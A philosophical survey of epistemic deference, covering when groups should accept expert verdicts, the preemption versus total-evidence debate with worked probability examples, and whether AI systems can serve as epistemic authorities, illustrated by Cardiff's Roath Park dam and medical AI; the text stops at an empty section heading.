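# Deferring to another community's expertise: when one group should accept another's verdicts, how it can withdraw that trust, and what this means for AI systems

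## What it means to hand a question over to another group

A group delegates epistemic authority, meaning authority on matters of knowledge and belief, when it makes a standing practice of accepting another party's verdicts on a topic in place of its own judgement. Courts, for example, accept the findings of forensic laboratories, governments follow vaccine committees, and physicists use theorems whose proofs they leave to mathematicians. This practice raises hard questions about when a group may reasonably accept a verdict it cannot check, how an outsider can tell a good source from a bad one, and how a group can withdraw its trust. These questions belong mainly to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for what they know. Some philosophers have recently begun to ask whether a group could trust an AI system in this way.

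A delegating group hands a question to a trusted group, or to an AI system in that group's place, and accepts the verdict. Deferring means believing or acting on a verdict because of who or what gave it, without having checked the reasons. Revoking means withdrawing the delegation in one case, for part of the topic, or altogether.

### A dam in Cardiff

Cardiff Council is legally responsible for the dam at Roath Park Lake, but its councillors did not have to work out the flood hydrology themselves. The council's *Roath Park Dam Project* reports that an inspection under the Reservoirs Act 1975 found that the spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, could not cope with a theoretical extreme flood, so the law requires works. According to The Cardiffian's *Delay to Roath Park Dam project sees costs soar* (2023), an independent government engineer reached a finding of this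 kind in 2014, and the council therefore had to propose a remedy.

The council is the delegating group here, but Parliament made the decision to defer for it, and for other reservoir owners, by statute. The council defers to a single engineer whose appointment is backed by institutions. The environmental regulator Natural Resources Wales explains in *Reservoir safety in Wales 2023-2025* that the engineer must belong to one of four specialist panels, and that the Institution of Civil Engineers recommends the candidates.

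The panels also help define the topic being handed over. Members of one panel may act only at reservoirs that do not directly block a watercourse, which presumably rules out a lake like Roath Park, where a dam holds back water from a stream. No panel is competent to decide what a park is for. The Cardiffian also reports that the works will probably mean draining the lake and may temporarily close the children's play area. Knowledge of hydraulics does not settle how much of that the neighbourhood should put up with. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* gives clearer examples: an economist who knows which policies maximise GDP has no special standing on whether to maximise GDP, and an epidemiologist has none on how to weigh infections against disruption to a child's schooling.

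In the report, the engineer states a belief, that the spillway is too small, and makes a decision, that the council must do something about it. According to Natural Resources Wales' *Reservoir Safety Reform*, reservoir owners have to act on the engineer's recommendations, so a councillor who privately thinks the flood figures are absurd still has to vote for the money. The council kept the choice of remedy, and it hired the engineering consultancy Arup to study the options.

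The terms for reservoir owners are fairly strict. In *Understand your reservoir inspection report*, Natural Resources Wales tells owners to appoint a qualified engineer within 14 days of receiving the report, partly to confirm that the planned work will satisfy the recommendation. The inspecting engineer also set a deadline for starting the work, which the council had missed by December 2022, and The Cardiffian reports that the council expects the £6 million it set aside to fall short. The owner remains ultimately responsible throughout, so the council is responsible for the dam even though someone else judges whether it is safe.

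Each recommendation lapses once the council has carried it out, but the council cannot end the wider arrangement because only a change in the law would lift its statutory duty. Others who delegate can withdraw more easily. For example, a patient can change doctors, and a court can refuse to hear a witness.

### Experts and authorities

The engineer is an expert and, for the council, also an epistemic authority, which is a different thing. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) quotes the most influential account of expertise, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this account, an expert on a topic has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people, and a very substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. In *Experts*, Grundmann uses two historical figures to show why an absolute threshold is needed. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, although any high-school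 student now knows things about the earth and sun that he did not. Franz Gall, who judged personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because nobody can judge personality that way competently.

If we define experts by how many true beliefs they have, we count some people who aren't experts. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no higher mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend and gets an instant answer to anything he asks. Max can produce many true mathematical beliefs, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it. This matters for delegation because a group that relied on Max would in fact be relying on his friend, and would lose its source of answers if the two fell out.

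Authority, by contrast, is a relation, and somebody can have it without being an expert. In an example that Jäger takes from the philosopher Michel Croce, a grandmother can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe even if she knows little zoology. An expert can also lack authority. Croce's *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* describes a chemist who publishes important research but works in isolation and has no social skills, so a layperson with a question would get nothing from her.

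Jäger defines a recognised epistemic authority relative to a domain D, a time t and an epistemic goal G. A is such an authority for S if and only if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach G, and A's ability comes from being in a substantially better epistemic position in D than S.

Most of the clauses restrict the claim. Authority holds for a particular S in a particular D, so the dam engineer need not be an authority for a colleague on the same panel. It also holds only at a particular time. If a doctor whose advice used to be sound tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as your authority. Authority also varies with the goal. A council wants a correct verdict, whereas a student wants to understand, and someone like Socrates may be good at helping others understand without having answers to give them. "Substantially" excludes small differences.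 If A is right 80% of the time and S 78%, Jäger would not normally call A an authority for S. Too large a gap is also a problem, since a layperson may be unable to follow anything the expert has to offer.

"Correctly believes" requires both that S believe in A's superiority and that A be superior, conditions that other philosophers use singly. Belief alone would make a water diviner an authority for any council that trusted him, and superiority alone would make an unknown genius an authority for people who had never heard of her. Because Jäger requires both, authority does not automatically pass down a chain. The Institution of Civil Engineers may be an authority for ministers on who is competent, and ministers may be one for the council, but the Institution is not an authority for the council if the council has no view of it. The definition is also weaker than it may look, because a correct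 belief can be a lucky one. A council that picked its engineer by lot and happened to be right in believing the engineer superior would satisfy it. Jäger treats how to identify an authority rationally as a separate question.

A party can therefore qualify without being an expert, which has made the definition useful to philosophers of AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts it and argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliable and better placed than their users. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange replies that these accounts must be wrong because machines already seem to serve as authorities, but this will not persuade anyone who doesn't share that intuition. The requirement that an authority be prepared to help is harder to apply to AI. Philosophers usually define testimony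 in terms of what the speaker intends to communicate, and *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI systems as sources of testimony, observes that present systems probably lack such intentions. One could instead interpret "prepared" as describing how a company has built the system and keeps it running. A machine might then qualify, but the user would be trusting the company as well. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the more modest claim that comparing AI with human experts shows only that AI is a potential source of authority, whether or not it is an expert.

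Lange also lists grounds for withholding or revisiting deference to such a system: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated it, evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Philosophers call such information a defeater. These grounds seem to justify withdrawing different amounts of trust. New evidence may undermine only one verdict, a domain mismatch rules out deference on part of the topic, and proof of systematic bias could end deference altogether. Philosophers also disagree about whether a verdict that survives all this should replace the user's own reasons, which they call preemption, or only be added to them.

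### Office, reputation and track record

Being *an* authority means knowing more, while being *in* authority means holding an office that entitles one to direct others. A panel engineer has both kinds of authority, and so does Jäger's head of a fire department, whose employer gave her command because of what she knows about fires. An engineer who retires from the panel keeps her knowledge, but reservoir owners no longer have to act on her opinion. Jäger also reports the philosopher Benjamin McMyler's point that one can obey an officeholder while doubting the order, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting that authority for the truth.

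Worsnip distinguishes two conceptions of expertise. The status conception counts anyone the public treats as a privileged authority on a subject as an expert, while the reliability conception requires a record of getting the subject right. The advice to defer to experts has a problem under either conception. Publicly recognized authorities are easy to find, but some of them are misinformed, biased or lying. A good record does merit deference, but checking it requires an independent way of knowing the answers, and anyone who has that hardly needs the expert.

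Worsnip tentatively suggests a compromise of treating someone as an expert if they have the public status and there are no strong positive reasons to think them unreliable. Cardiff does roughly this. Panel membership is a status, and the Institution's recommendation is supposed to tie it to competence. The compromise does little for people who think the certifying institution is corrupt, since they believe they already have strong reasons to doubt the people it certifies. How well the compromise works in a given case depends on how well the institution identifies competent people, which the status alone doesn't show.

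### Hardwig's argument for relying on others

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes the classic case for handing questions over to others. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition p and B has none. B has not investigated p, could not do so without long training, if at all, and cannot assess A's evidence or perhaps even understand it. But B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is then rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, with the odd result that people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

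He goes further and attacks the ideal of thinking for oneself. A person can stop depending on a particular expert by studying the subject, but someone who tried this with every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because nobody has time to become informed about everything they believe. Laypeople may raise objections, but they have to let the expert decide whether those objections are sound, because only someone with the training can tell.

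Experts also have to rely on others within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article, with 99 authors, on the production of short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him how the team had worked. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through millions of photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that involved charm. One of these groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article. They were all experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for. It would have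 been pointless for one person to try to do all the work alone, because better techniques would have made the result obsolete long before it was finished.

Suppose person A knows claim m. C relies on A for m, and knows that m implies o. D relies on C for o and on B for n, and knows that n and o together imply p. Nobody has all the evidence for p. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows p and no individual does. He leaves the choice to the reader, though he suspects the second will be easier to accept.

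Hardwig says that B has no evidence for p, only evidence that A is reliable about it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, replies that B's good reason to trust A is itself evidence for p, and Worsnip reports that recent work has moved the same way. The reply seems right, but it does little damage to Hardwig's argument, which needs only the observation that B's reasons depend on A's. If a thousand people believe p on A's word, the case for p is no stronger than A made it.

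The larger gap in Hardwig's account is what counts as a good reason for B to trust A. Hardwig concedes that laypeople who cannot follow an expert's reasoning also cannot establish that the person is an expert, though they can expose the more obvious quacks. B can ask C about A, but then B needs a reason to trust C. Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse deference on personal grounds, such as that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks such charges matter more coming from outsiders, because peers can test the argument itself. Yet he also describes rational deference as sometimes passive and uncritical. He argues strongly against doing everything oneself but says little about how sensible trust differs from blind trust. Goldman took up that problem in 2001 by proposing criteria that laypeople could use to compare experts.

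### Groups that know and groups that defer

If the community itself can know p, then a group can be an authority in its own right. Croce thinks the simplest view, that a group knows something when all or most of its members do, fits modern research badly. The example of the 99 physicists supports him. In his own example, a team of engineers tests a material for drones. Each engineer runs one part of the test and enters the results in a computer, which combines them and reliably predicts that the material is resilient enough. Croce thinks the team knows this, although no single engineer does.

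He then defines a collective expert as a group that has more true beliefs in a domain than most agents, along with research abilities such as thoroughness, curiosity and open-mindedness. He draws on the philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Miranda Fricker to explain how a group can be open-minded. Its members jointly commit to open-mindedness as a body, and the group then reliably acts accordingly, for example by reconsidering its theories when it meets counter-evidence. People who are stubborn in their private lives can therefore belong to an open-minded team. Sean Cordell objects that only individuals make commitments, even when they make them in a role. Croce answers that each member has to contribute to the group's open-mindedness, but no individual member needs to have that trait, just as no single engineer knew the result of the test.

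The research condition seems misplaced for delegation. Grundmann points out that some fields have experts but no research to advance, such as the origin and quality of wine, and a panel of engineers can earn a council's trust without contributing anything new to the science of dams. The council needs a group that is better placed than it is to answer its question and is prepared to help. This is Jäger's condition for individuals, and he expects much of what he says about them to carry over to groups. Whether a group is prepared to help depends largely on how it is organised, since somebody has to answer the council's letter in words the council can use.

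Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, apply Croce's account to machines. They deny that an AI system can be an expert, because it lacks the required relation to understanding and shows none of the required intellectual abilities. According to *New Publication*, a notice on the website of the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow such systems at most a "weak" authority in certain contexts. But a person who has properly mastered a system can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both expert and authority. On this view, a hospital that relies on a diagnostic program should trust the radiologist and the program together. The proposal is less useful where no human involved is competent to master the system.

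The same account explains how a group can defer, although Croce does not use it for that. Cardiff Council defers when its members are jointly committed to accepting the engineer's verdict as a body and the council reliably acts on it through its budget and contracts. Individual councillors need not believe the report. When the council missed the deadline, it failed to act on the verdict, but such a lapse need not mean that anyone has withdrawn trust. Revoking trust is also an act of the group. A council can keep paying for inspections long after most of its members have stopped believing in them, and it can formally dismiss its engineers while a majority of members may still trust their word over anyone else's.

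## Whether an expert verdict should replace one's own reasons

A councillor who votes for the engineer's recommendation may still have reasons of her own about the dam. Perhaps she has walked past the spillway after every storm for thirty years and has never seen it full. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with these reasons once the engineer has given a verdict. On the preemption view, the verdict replaces her reasons. On the total evidence view, the verdict is strong evidence that she should weigh with everything else she knows.

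### Preemption and the track record

Preemption began as a theory of political authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a citizen's own reasons for acting, and Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in a 2012 book. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, uses Zagzebski's example of a red light to explain the idea before arguing against it. A driver who stops because the law requires it still knows that she is late, but she does not weigh her hurry or the price of a ticket against the law. Zagzebski thinks we should treat an authority's belief in the same way. It becomes our reason for believing, and we keep our old reasons without using them.

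Jäger separates two demands in this view. The layperson must adopt the authority's belief or degree of confidence, and she must hold it only because the authority does. She could meet only the first by accepting the authority's belief while still counting her own reasons as support for it.

The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose someone first makes up her own mind and then, where she and the authority differ, gives the authority's answer some extra weight. Where the extra weight changes her answer, her error rate falls to the authority's, but in the other cases she keeps her own answer and is wrong as often as before. She can therefore match the authority's record only by following the authority every time.

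Zagzebski also draws on experiments on guessing, which Lackey describes. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, apparently to match the pattern, and so are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski advises people to do as the rats do and always follow an expert once they have found one.

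### What the less reliable opinion is worth

Suppose an expert answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a layperson answers it correctly 70% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely at the outset. Their errors are independent, so the layperson is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the expert gets wrong. Four things can then happen:

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
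|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 63% | 27% |
| Expert wrong | 7% | 3% |

The two agree on 66 of every 100 questions, and their shared answer is right on 63 of those, or about 95%. They disagree on the other 34, and the expert is right on 27 of those, or about 79%.

The layperson should therefore accept the expert's answer even when she disagrees. As Raz predicted, deferring only some of the time would make her less accurate. If she sided with herself in half of the disagreements, she would be right 80% of the time overall instead of 90%.

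But her own opinion does help her judge how sure to be. If she ignored it, she would be 90% sure every time, which is too little when the two agree and too much when they disagree. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, squares the gap between a person's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Being 90% sure every time gives an average score of 0.090, while being 95% sure when they agree and 79% sure when they disagree lowers it to 0.084. The improvement is small, but it can change what people do. A hospital that operates only when it is at least 85% sure would operate when the two opinions agree and order another test when they don't. If it used only the expert's verdict, it would be 90% sure in both cases and operate in both.

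So one should accept the authority's answer, as the preemptionist says, but use all the evidence, including one's own reasons, to decide how confident to be in it, as the defender of total evidence says. Raz's argument misses this difference because it counts only right and wrong answers. Lackey makes the related point that a person could follow the authority every time because its word always outweighs her own reasons, without replacing them, and she would do exactly as well as the rats. The track-record argument therefore does not distinguish outweighing from replacing, and outweighing does slightly better once confidence counts.

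A delegating group has more opinions to weigh against the expert's than an individual does. Suppose the expert's opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an answer and one layperson's gives 7 to 3. If three laypeople with independent errors all oppose the expert, their combined odds are 343 to 27, or nearly 13 to 1, and the probability that they are right and the expert is wrong is about 59%. A council should not count its votes this way, because councillors who have read the same newspaper and listened to the same residents do not err independently. But the members' combined opinions can still matter even if every member knows less than the expert.

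### Reasons the expert already has

The arithmetic also assumes that the expert hasn't already taken the layperson's reasons into account. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reject this assumption in the best recent defence of preemption, the workshop paper *Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*. They argue that an authority's belief acts as an undercutting defeater, information that stops some evidence from supporting a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. If I learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, the wall's red look no longer gives me a reason to think that it is red, although it may be. Similarly, they argue, learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and has done it better, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly.

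This fits the councillor fairly well. The engineer knows that spillways stay dry for decades and has allowed for it, because the question is about a flood far larger than any the councillor has seen. If the councillor treats her thirty years of walks as evidence against the verdict, she counts the same fact twice. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of a conclusion, partly because of a reason that alone would support it at odds of 7 to 3. A layperson who adds that reason again will end up about 95% sure, when she should have stayed at 90%.

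The philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that an expert's verdict should not replace one's own reasons. As Jäger reports her argument, let *a* be the fact that an authority believes p, and let *r* be the layperson's own reason for p. Then p is more probable given both *a* and *r* than given *a* alone, provided that the two reasons are consistent and logically independent and neither makes the other less likely. These conditions are not quite enough, because *r* must also still bear on p for someone who already knows *a*, and it won't if the authority has fully taken it into account. So Dormandy's argument works if the expert lacked the layperson's reason, and otherwise Constantin and Grundmann's does.

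Jäger thinks double counting is less of a problem than this suggests. He says that if I learn that the authority believes p partly because of *r*, I have learned something different from *r*, so I may be able to add the two together. They are different reasons, but they seem to carry the same information.

A lot therefore depends on how often experts have considered what laypeople know. Jäger doubts that they often have, and retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. Bocheński's instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation he chose to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason, and took off. Bocheński followed him. The instructor had probably not worked through the student's calculations. I suspect most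 people would have followed him anyway, but a student who had found, say, a new mast on the lower route would have been foolish to keep quiet.

Constantin and Grundmann allow a layperson to rely on her own evidence when her method of answering a question is at least as good as the expert's, on the ground that the question then lies outside the expert's domain. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Jäger objects that the astronomer would lose his authority even if she saw the comet, which would be odd because she would have confirmed his prediction. This seems less odd given that Jäger himself defines authority relative to a time. Once she has looked at the sky, she is better placed than someone who has only calculated to say whether the comet is visible, whatever she sees, and the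 astronomer remains her authority on where it will be next month. The difficulty with Constantin and Grundmann's answer is that the layperson has to judge when her own method is good enough, and people who are badly wrong often think that it is.

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue formally that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on how reliably it was formed. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument, but only for a narrower version of the preemption thesis.

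Dormandy and Jäger also object to what preemption does to a person's grounds for belief. Philosophers distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief because of them. A juror who has heard compelling evidence but decides by tossing a coin has good reasons and doesn't use them. A layperson who has good reasons of her own but switches to relying only on the expert likewise stops using hers. She is still much better off than the juror, because the expert's word is also a good reason, but she loses a second support for her belief, which she would need if the first one failed.

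### Trusting the wrong authority

Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who trust the wrong authorities. Zagzebski accepts two grounds for treating someone as an authority. One is that I conscientiously judge that beliefs I take from that person will survive my careful reflection better than beliefs I work out alone. Lackey points out that someone raised among white supremacists can sincerely make this judgement about the group's teachers, because she reflects with beliefs that the group gave her. The group's teachings will survive her reflection better if the community is more closed. Preemption would then make it rational for her to accept those teachings and set aside whatever she knows to the contrary.

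Jäger replies that this works only if believing that someone is an authority is enough to make them one. His own definition also requires real superiority, so racist teachers are not authorities. That is a good reply about how to use the word, but the woman in the closed community cannot tell that the definition excludes her teachers, and Jäger admits that the practical problem remains. Grundmann has suggested that a layperson can check an authority without knowing the field, by noticing that other authorities disagree, that the supposed authority has made a logical mistake, or that a claim implies something false about another subject. Jäger answers that a thoroughly corrupt society may not offer any of these checks.

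In another of Lackey's cases, a woman considers her pastor an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Zagzebski can say that such an outrageous claim destroys the woman's belief in his authority. But the claim is outrageous only in light of everything else the woman knows about men and women, and preemption requires her to set that knowledge aside. If she uses it to judge the pastor, she is still weighing evidence.

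Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, accepts the premise but disputes the conclusion. He thinks laypeople should not use their own reasons from within a field against an expert in it, or reject an expert's judgement simply because it is outrageous, since some outrageous judgements are true. Preemption still lets them reject some of these judgements in other ways, and he thinks this is enough. He seems right about physics, where a correct result can sound absurd to anyone without training. He is less convincing about the pastor, because the woman's own knowledge is a better guide than any dispute among churches she might look up.

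Lackey has also written about "predatory experts", who exploit people's trust in them. Jäger gives the example of Larry Nassar, the national medical coordinator of USA Gymnastics, who sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. A patient who sets aside her own sense that something is wrong gives up evidence that might have protected her. A preemptionist can reply that her alarm is evidence about the doctor's honesty, not about medicine, so she may still act on it. But an abuser in this position can present abuse as a medical procedure, which his patient believes she cannot judge. Limiting deference to the expert's field may not protect her, because a dishonest expert can lie about what the field includes.

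People may one day have to give up even an honest authority, and Lackey thinks those who have preempted for years will then be in serious trouble. They have had no need to look for other evidence, hear opposing views or think the matter through, so when they reject the authority they have almost nothing left to rely on. Groups face the same problem. Preemption saves them effort while the trust lasts but makes that trust much harder to revoke. If nobody at a council has followed the reasoning about its reservoir, the council can dismiss the engineer but has no good way to choose the next one.

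Lackey therefore wants us to treat experts as advisors, weighing their testimony as jurors weigh that of expert witnesses from both sides. In her earlier paper, *To preempt or not to preempt*, she argued more cautiously that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them. The obvious objection to the advisor model, which comes from Hardwig's work, is that somebody who knows nothing about gunshot residue has nothing to weigh against a forensic scientist's report. Lackey answers that such a person may still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable, and may rightly give the report so much weight that they are almost bound to accept it. They then believe what a preemptionist would, but unlike the preemptionist they remain ready to use other evidence if it turns up.

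Arnon Keren bases his defense of preemption on the nature of trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that a listener who still weighs her own reasons has not done so. Jäger replies that this shows only what complete trust would involve, and leaves open whether complete trust is reasonable, since people can also trust partially.

Jäger's own main objection, first made in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that people often go to an authority to understand something. Understanding a subject means seeing how the reasons for and against a claim fit together and how much each one counts. A good teacher wants a pupil to see where his reasons go wrong, not to throw them out and write down the right answer. A preemptionist can reply that the pupil may accept the answer on authority and still study the reasons. I think this reply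 succeeds for a group that only wants a verdict. But a delegating group also has to notice when the trusted group starts to make mistakes, and for that some of its members need to understand the subject.

Even if we reject preemption, laypeople are not free to believe whatever they like. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what positive duties they might still have towards people who know more than they do. The 90/70 example suggests a modest duty to accept the expert's answer unless they have a reason that the expert probably missed, and to let their own opinion affect only how sure they are.

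### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange applies the debate to machines and defines AI preemptionism as the view that the output of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since a system built for a narrow task does not get tired, gives reproducible results, and can improve faster than a human expert. He adds that such systems work free of social and economic pressure, which is harder to accept because the companies that build them are under both. He also notes that language models can change their answer to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options.

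Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is a machine. His first point is that no authority knows everything, yet users impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. This is a worry about psychology, but Lange could have made a stronger one. A program that reads chest X-rays typically receives an image, and has no information about the patient's recent travel or family history unless somebody enters it. Constantin and Grundmann's defence of preemption depends on the authority having evaluated the layperson's evidence. The program has not evaluated anything outside its input, and the doctor can know this. Their defence still holds for what is visible in the image.

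Lange also thinks that people will find it harder to escape a corrupt source when the source is a machine. Members of a human community can sometimes spot bias or inconsistency in their leaders, whereas algorithms can shape what people see without those people noticing. He says that AI systems do not show hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that a user could follow. This is too strong as a general claim, because many language models now write out their reasoning and express doubt, although what they write need not reflect how they reached the answer. A hospital can also test a program on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, which it could hardly ask a doctor to work through. Users therefore have fewer signs of error in a single case than they would with a person, but they can get a much better record of the system's accuracy over many cases.

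His third argument is that a doctor who defers to an opaque program gives up her own reasons and gets none in exchange, whereas a doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, because they share a training. Lackey's chapter describes a parallel case between humans, in which Matilda, an oncologist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a very competent colleague told her so in passing. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know the diagnosis, but thinks she is in no position to assert it as an expert, because she cannot answer the patient's questions. A doctor who reads out a program's verdict is in the same position, even when the verdict is right.

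Lange instead treats the output as a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule that the user defers unless one of four defeaters applies. These include a question outside the validated domain and reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange's rule is mostly not a total evidence view, although Lange calls it one. Suppose a doctor and a program read the same scan. The doctor is right 70% of the time, the program is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The doctor sees nothing wrong, but the program reports a tumour. None of Lange's four exceptions applies: the scan lies within the validated domain, nobody has found signs of bias, the doctor is not comparably reliable, and she has no evidence beyond what the program had. So she defers. If deferring means taking over the verdict as it stands, she will disregard her own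 reading and be 90% sure that there is a tumour, when on her total evidence she should be about 79% sure. In cases like this one, Lange's rule amounts to preemption with a list of defeaters, which is close to what Constantin and Grundmann defend.

Lange could reply that by deferring he means giving the output a lot of weight. He writes of "partial aggregation" and wants users to keep considering their own reasons. But then the rule no longer settles how much weight to give, which is what the doctor needed to know. The rule's exceptions are also too coarse. Suppose a second program, right 85% of the time, disagrees with the first, and their errors are independent too. The first program is then about 61% likely to be right. Under Lange's rule, the doctor either suspends her deference or ignores the second program, depending on whether she regards 85% as "comparable" to 90%. The sensible response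 is somewhere between the two.

The exception for new evidence works best. A doctor who knows something the program wasn't given can enter it and run the program again, or weigh it against the output herself. In this case Lange does combine the two sets of reasons.

A hospital could get most of what he wants with a different procedure. The doctor records her own reading before she sees the program's. The hospital accepts the program's answer by default, but sends every disagreement to a third reader. With the numbers above, it would send on 34 scans in every 100, including seven of the ten that the program gets wrong. The third reader would not see the other three, because the doctor makes the same mistake on them. How well this works in practice depends on how often doctors and programs make the same errors, which only trials can show.

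This procedure would also better preserve the doctor's skill. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose the ability to check the system, and he claims his rule prevents this because they must stay alert for exceptions. Yet a doctor could watch for all four exceptions without reading a scan closely. She is more likely to keep the skill if she has to commit to her own reading first.

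Lange draws two further conclusions, and both seem right. First, there is a case for human oversight that does not depend on moral considerations, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. Second, few current systems qualify for deference, because a system needs sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to detect its errors. He thinks narrow medical imaging programs come close after rigorous clinical validation.

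### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange's rule applies only to systems that are authorities, and philosophers disagree about whether any are. Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems may qualify. According to Lange, Hauswald holds that an authority must be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge but need not have beliefs. Jäger lists Hauswald among the philosophers who think preemption is never appropriate, even towards human authorities. One can therefore call a machine an authority without agreeing to let its verdicts replace one's own reasons.

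In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that people have a duty to rely on a system just because its predictions are very accurate, since it lacks understanding. But the track-record argument doesn't depend on understanding, because a program that is right 90% of the time will outperform a person who is right 70% of the time even if it understands nothing. Understanding matters more when a case differs from the program's test cases, because someone who understands the subject is more likely to notice the difference.

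Other objections concern responsibility. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely held view that modern collaborative science needs trust, not merely reliance, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. Scientists now depend on opaque AI applications that don't fit this view. Mizrahi (2025), replying to Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, goes further and argues that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility.

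I doubt that this follows. We can learn the truth from a source that is accountable to nobody, and Jäger's definition doesn't require accountability. But groups have good reasons to care about it when they delegate. An adviser who could lose her licence has a motive to be careful, and a council that was badly advised has someone from whom to seek redress. With an AI system, both the motive and the redress depend on the company that supplies it or the people who chose to use it, so a group that wants accountability has to arrange it with them.

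The philosopher Boisseau (2026) criticizes the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori reply that Boisseau's objections fail against their version of the analogy, which makes only a modest claim about authority. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert, and that AI is a new kind of case in which the categories overlap. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, offers some support for this, arguing that instruments that learn from data blur the line between instrument and agent because they carry out inferences that scientists used to make themselves. However, Žliobaitė does not attribute agency to them in any strong sense.

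The argument about preemption would continue even if we called AI an instrument. People usually treat a thermometer the way Zagzebski recommends treating an authority. They accept its reading and do not average it with their own guess. But if it shows 40 degrees while snow is falling, they use their own evidence to conclude that it is broken. A doctor who calls her diagnostic program an instrument still has to decide what to do when its diagnosis differs from hers.

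Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, consider whether medical AI could challenge the authority of doctors by examining what it can claim to "know". One serious doubt is that a program trained on patient records learns correlations, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know about causes. Suppose doctors in a hospital give an effective drug mainly to their sickest patients. The records will show that patients on the drug die more often, and a program can use this pattern to predict deaths accurately. A doctor who took the same pattern as advice about treatment would wrongly withhold the drug.

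This is a strong argument against deferring to such a program about treatment, but a weak one against deferring to it about diagnosis. To tell whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, a doctor may need only a reliable correlation between images and tumours. A program could also help with causal questions if it drew on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. But the argument does show that a system can be good at predicting what will happen to a patient under present care and still be bad at predicting what would happen if the care changed. A hospital that has tested a program only on present care therefore has no reason yet to trust its predictions about changing that care.

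## How outsiders can judge which group to trust

A council that wants to defer to a competent engineer has to find one first, and it seems to need engineering knowledge to do that. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same problem when he asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form. A novice hears two supposed experts contradict each other. She has no opinions in their field, or none that she trusts, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one over the other.

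Alvin Goldman thinks an outsider can sometimes tell which of two disagreeing experts to trust, because she can judge the experts even when she can't judge the question. She might look at how they argue, how many other experts agree with each of them, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

### Arguments and performance in debate

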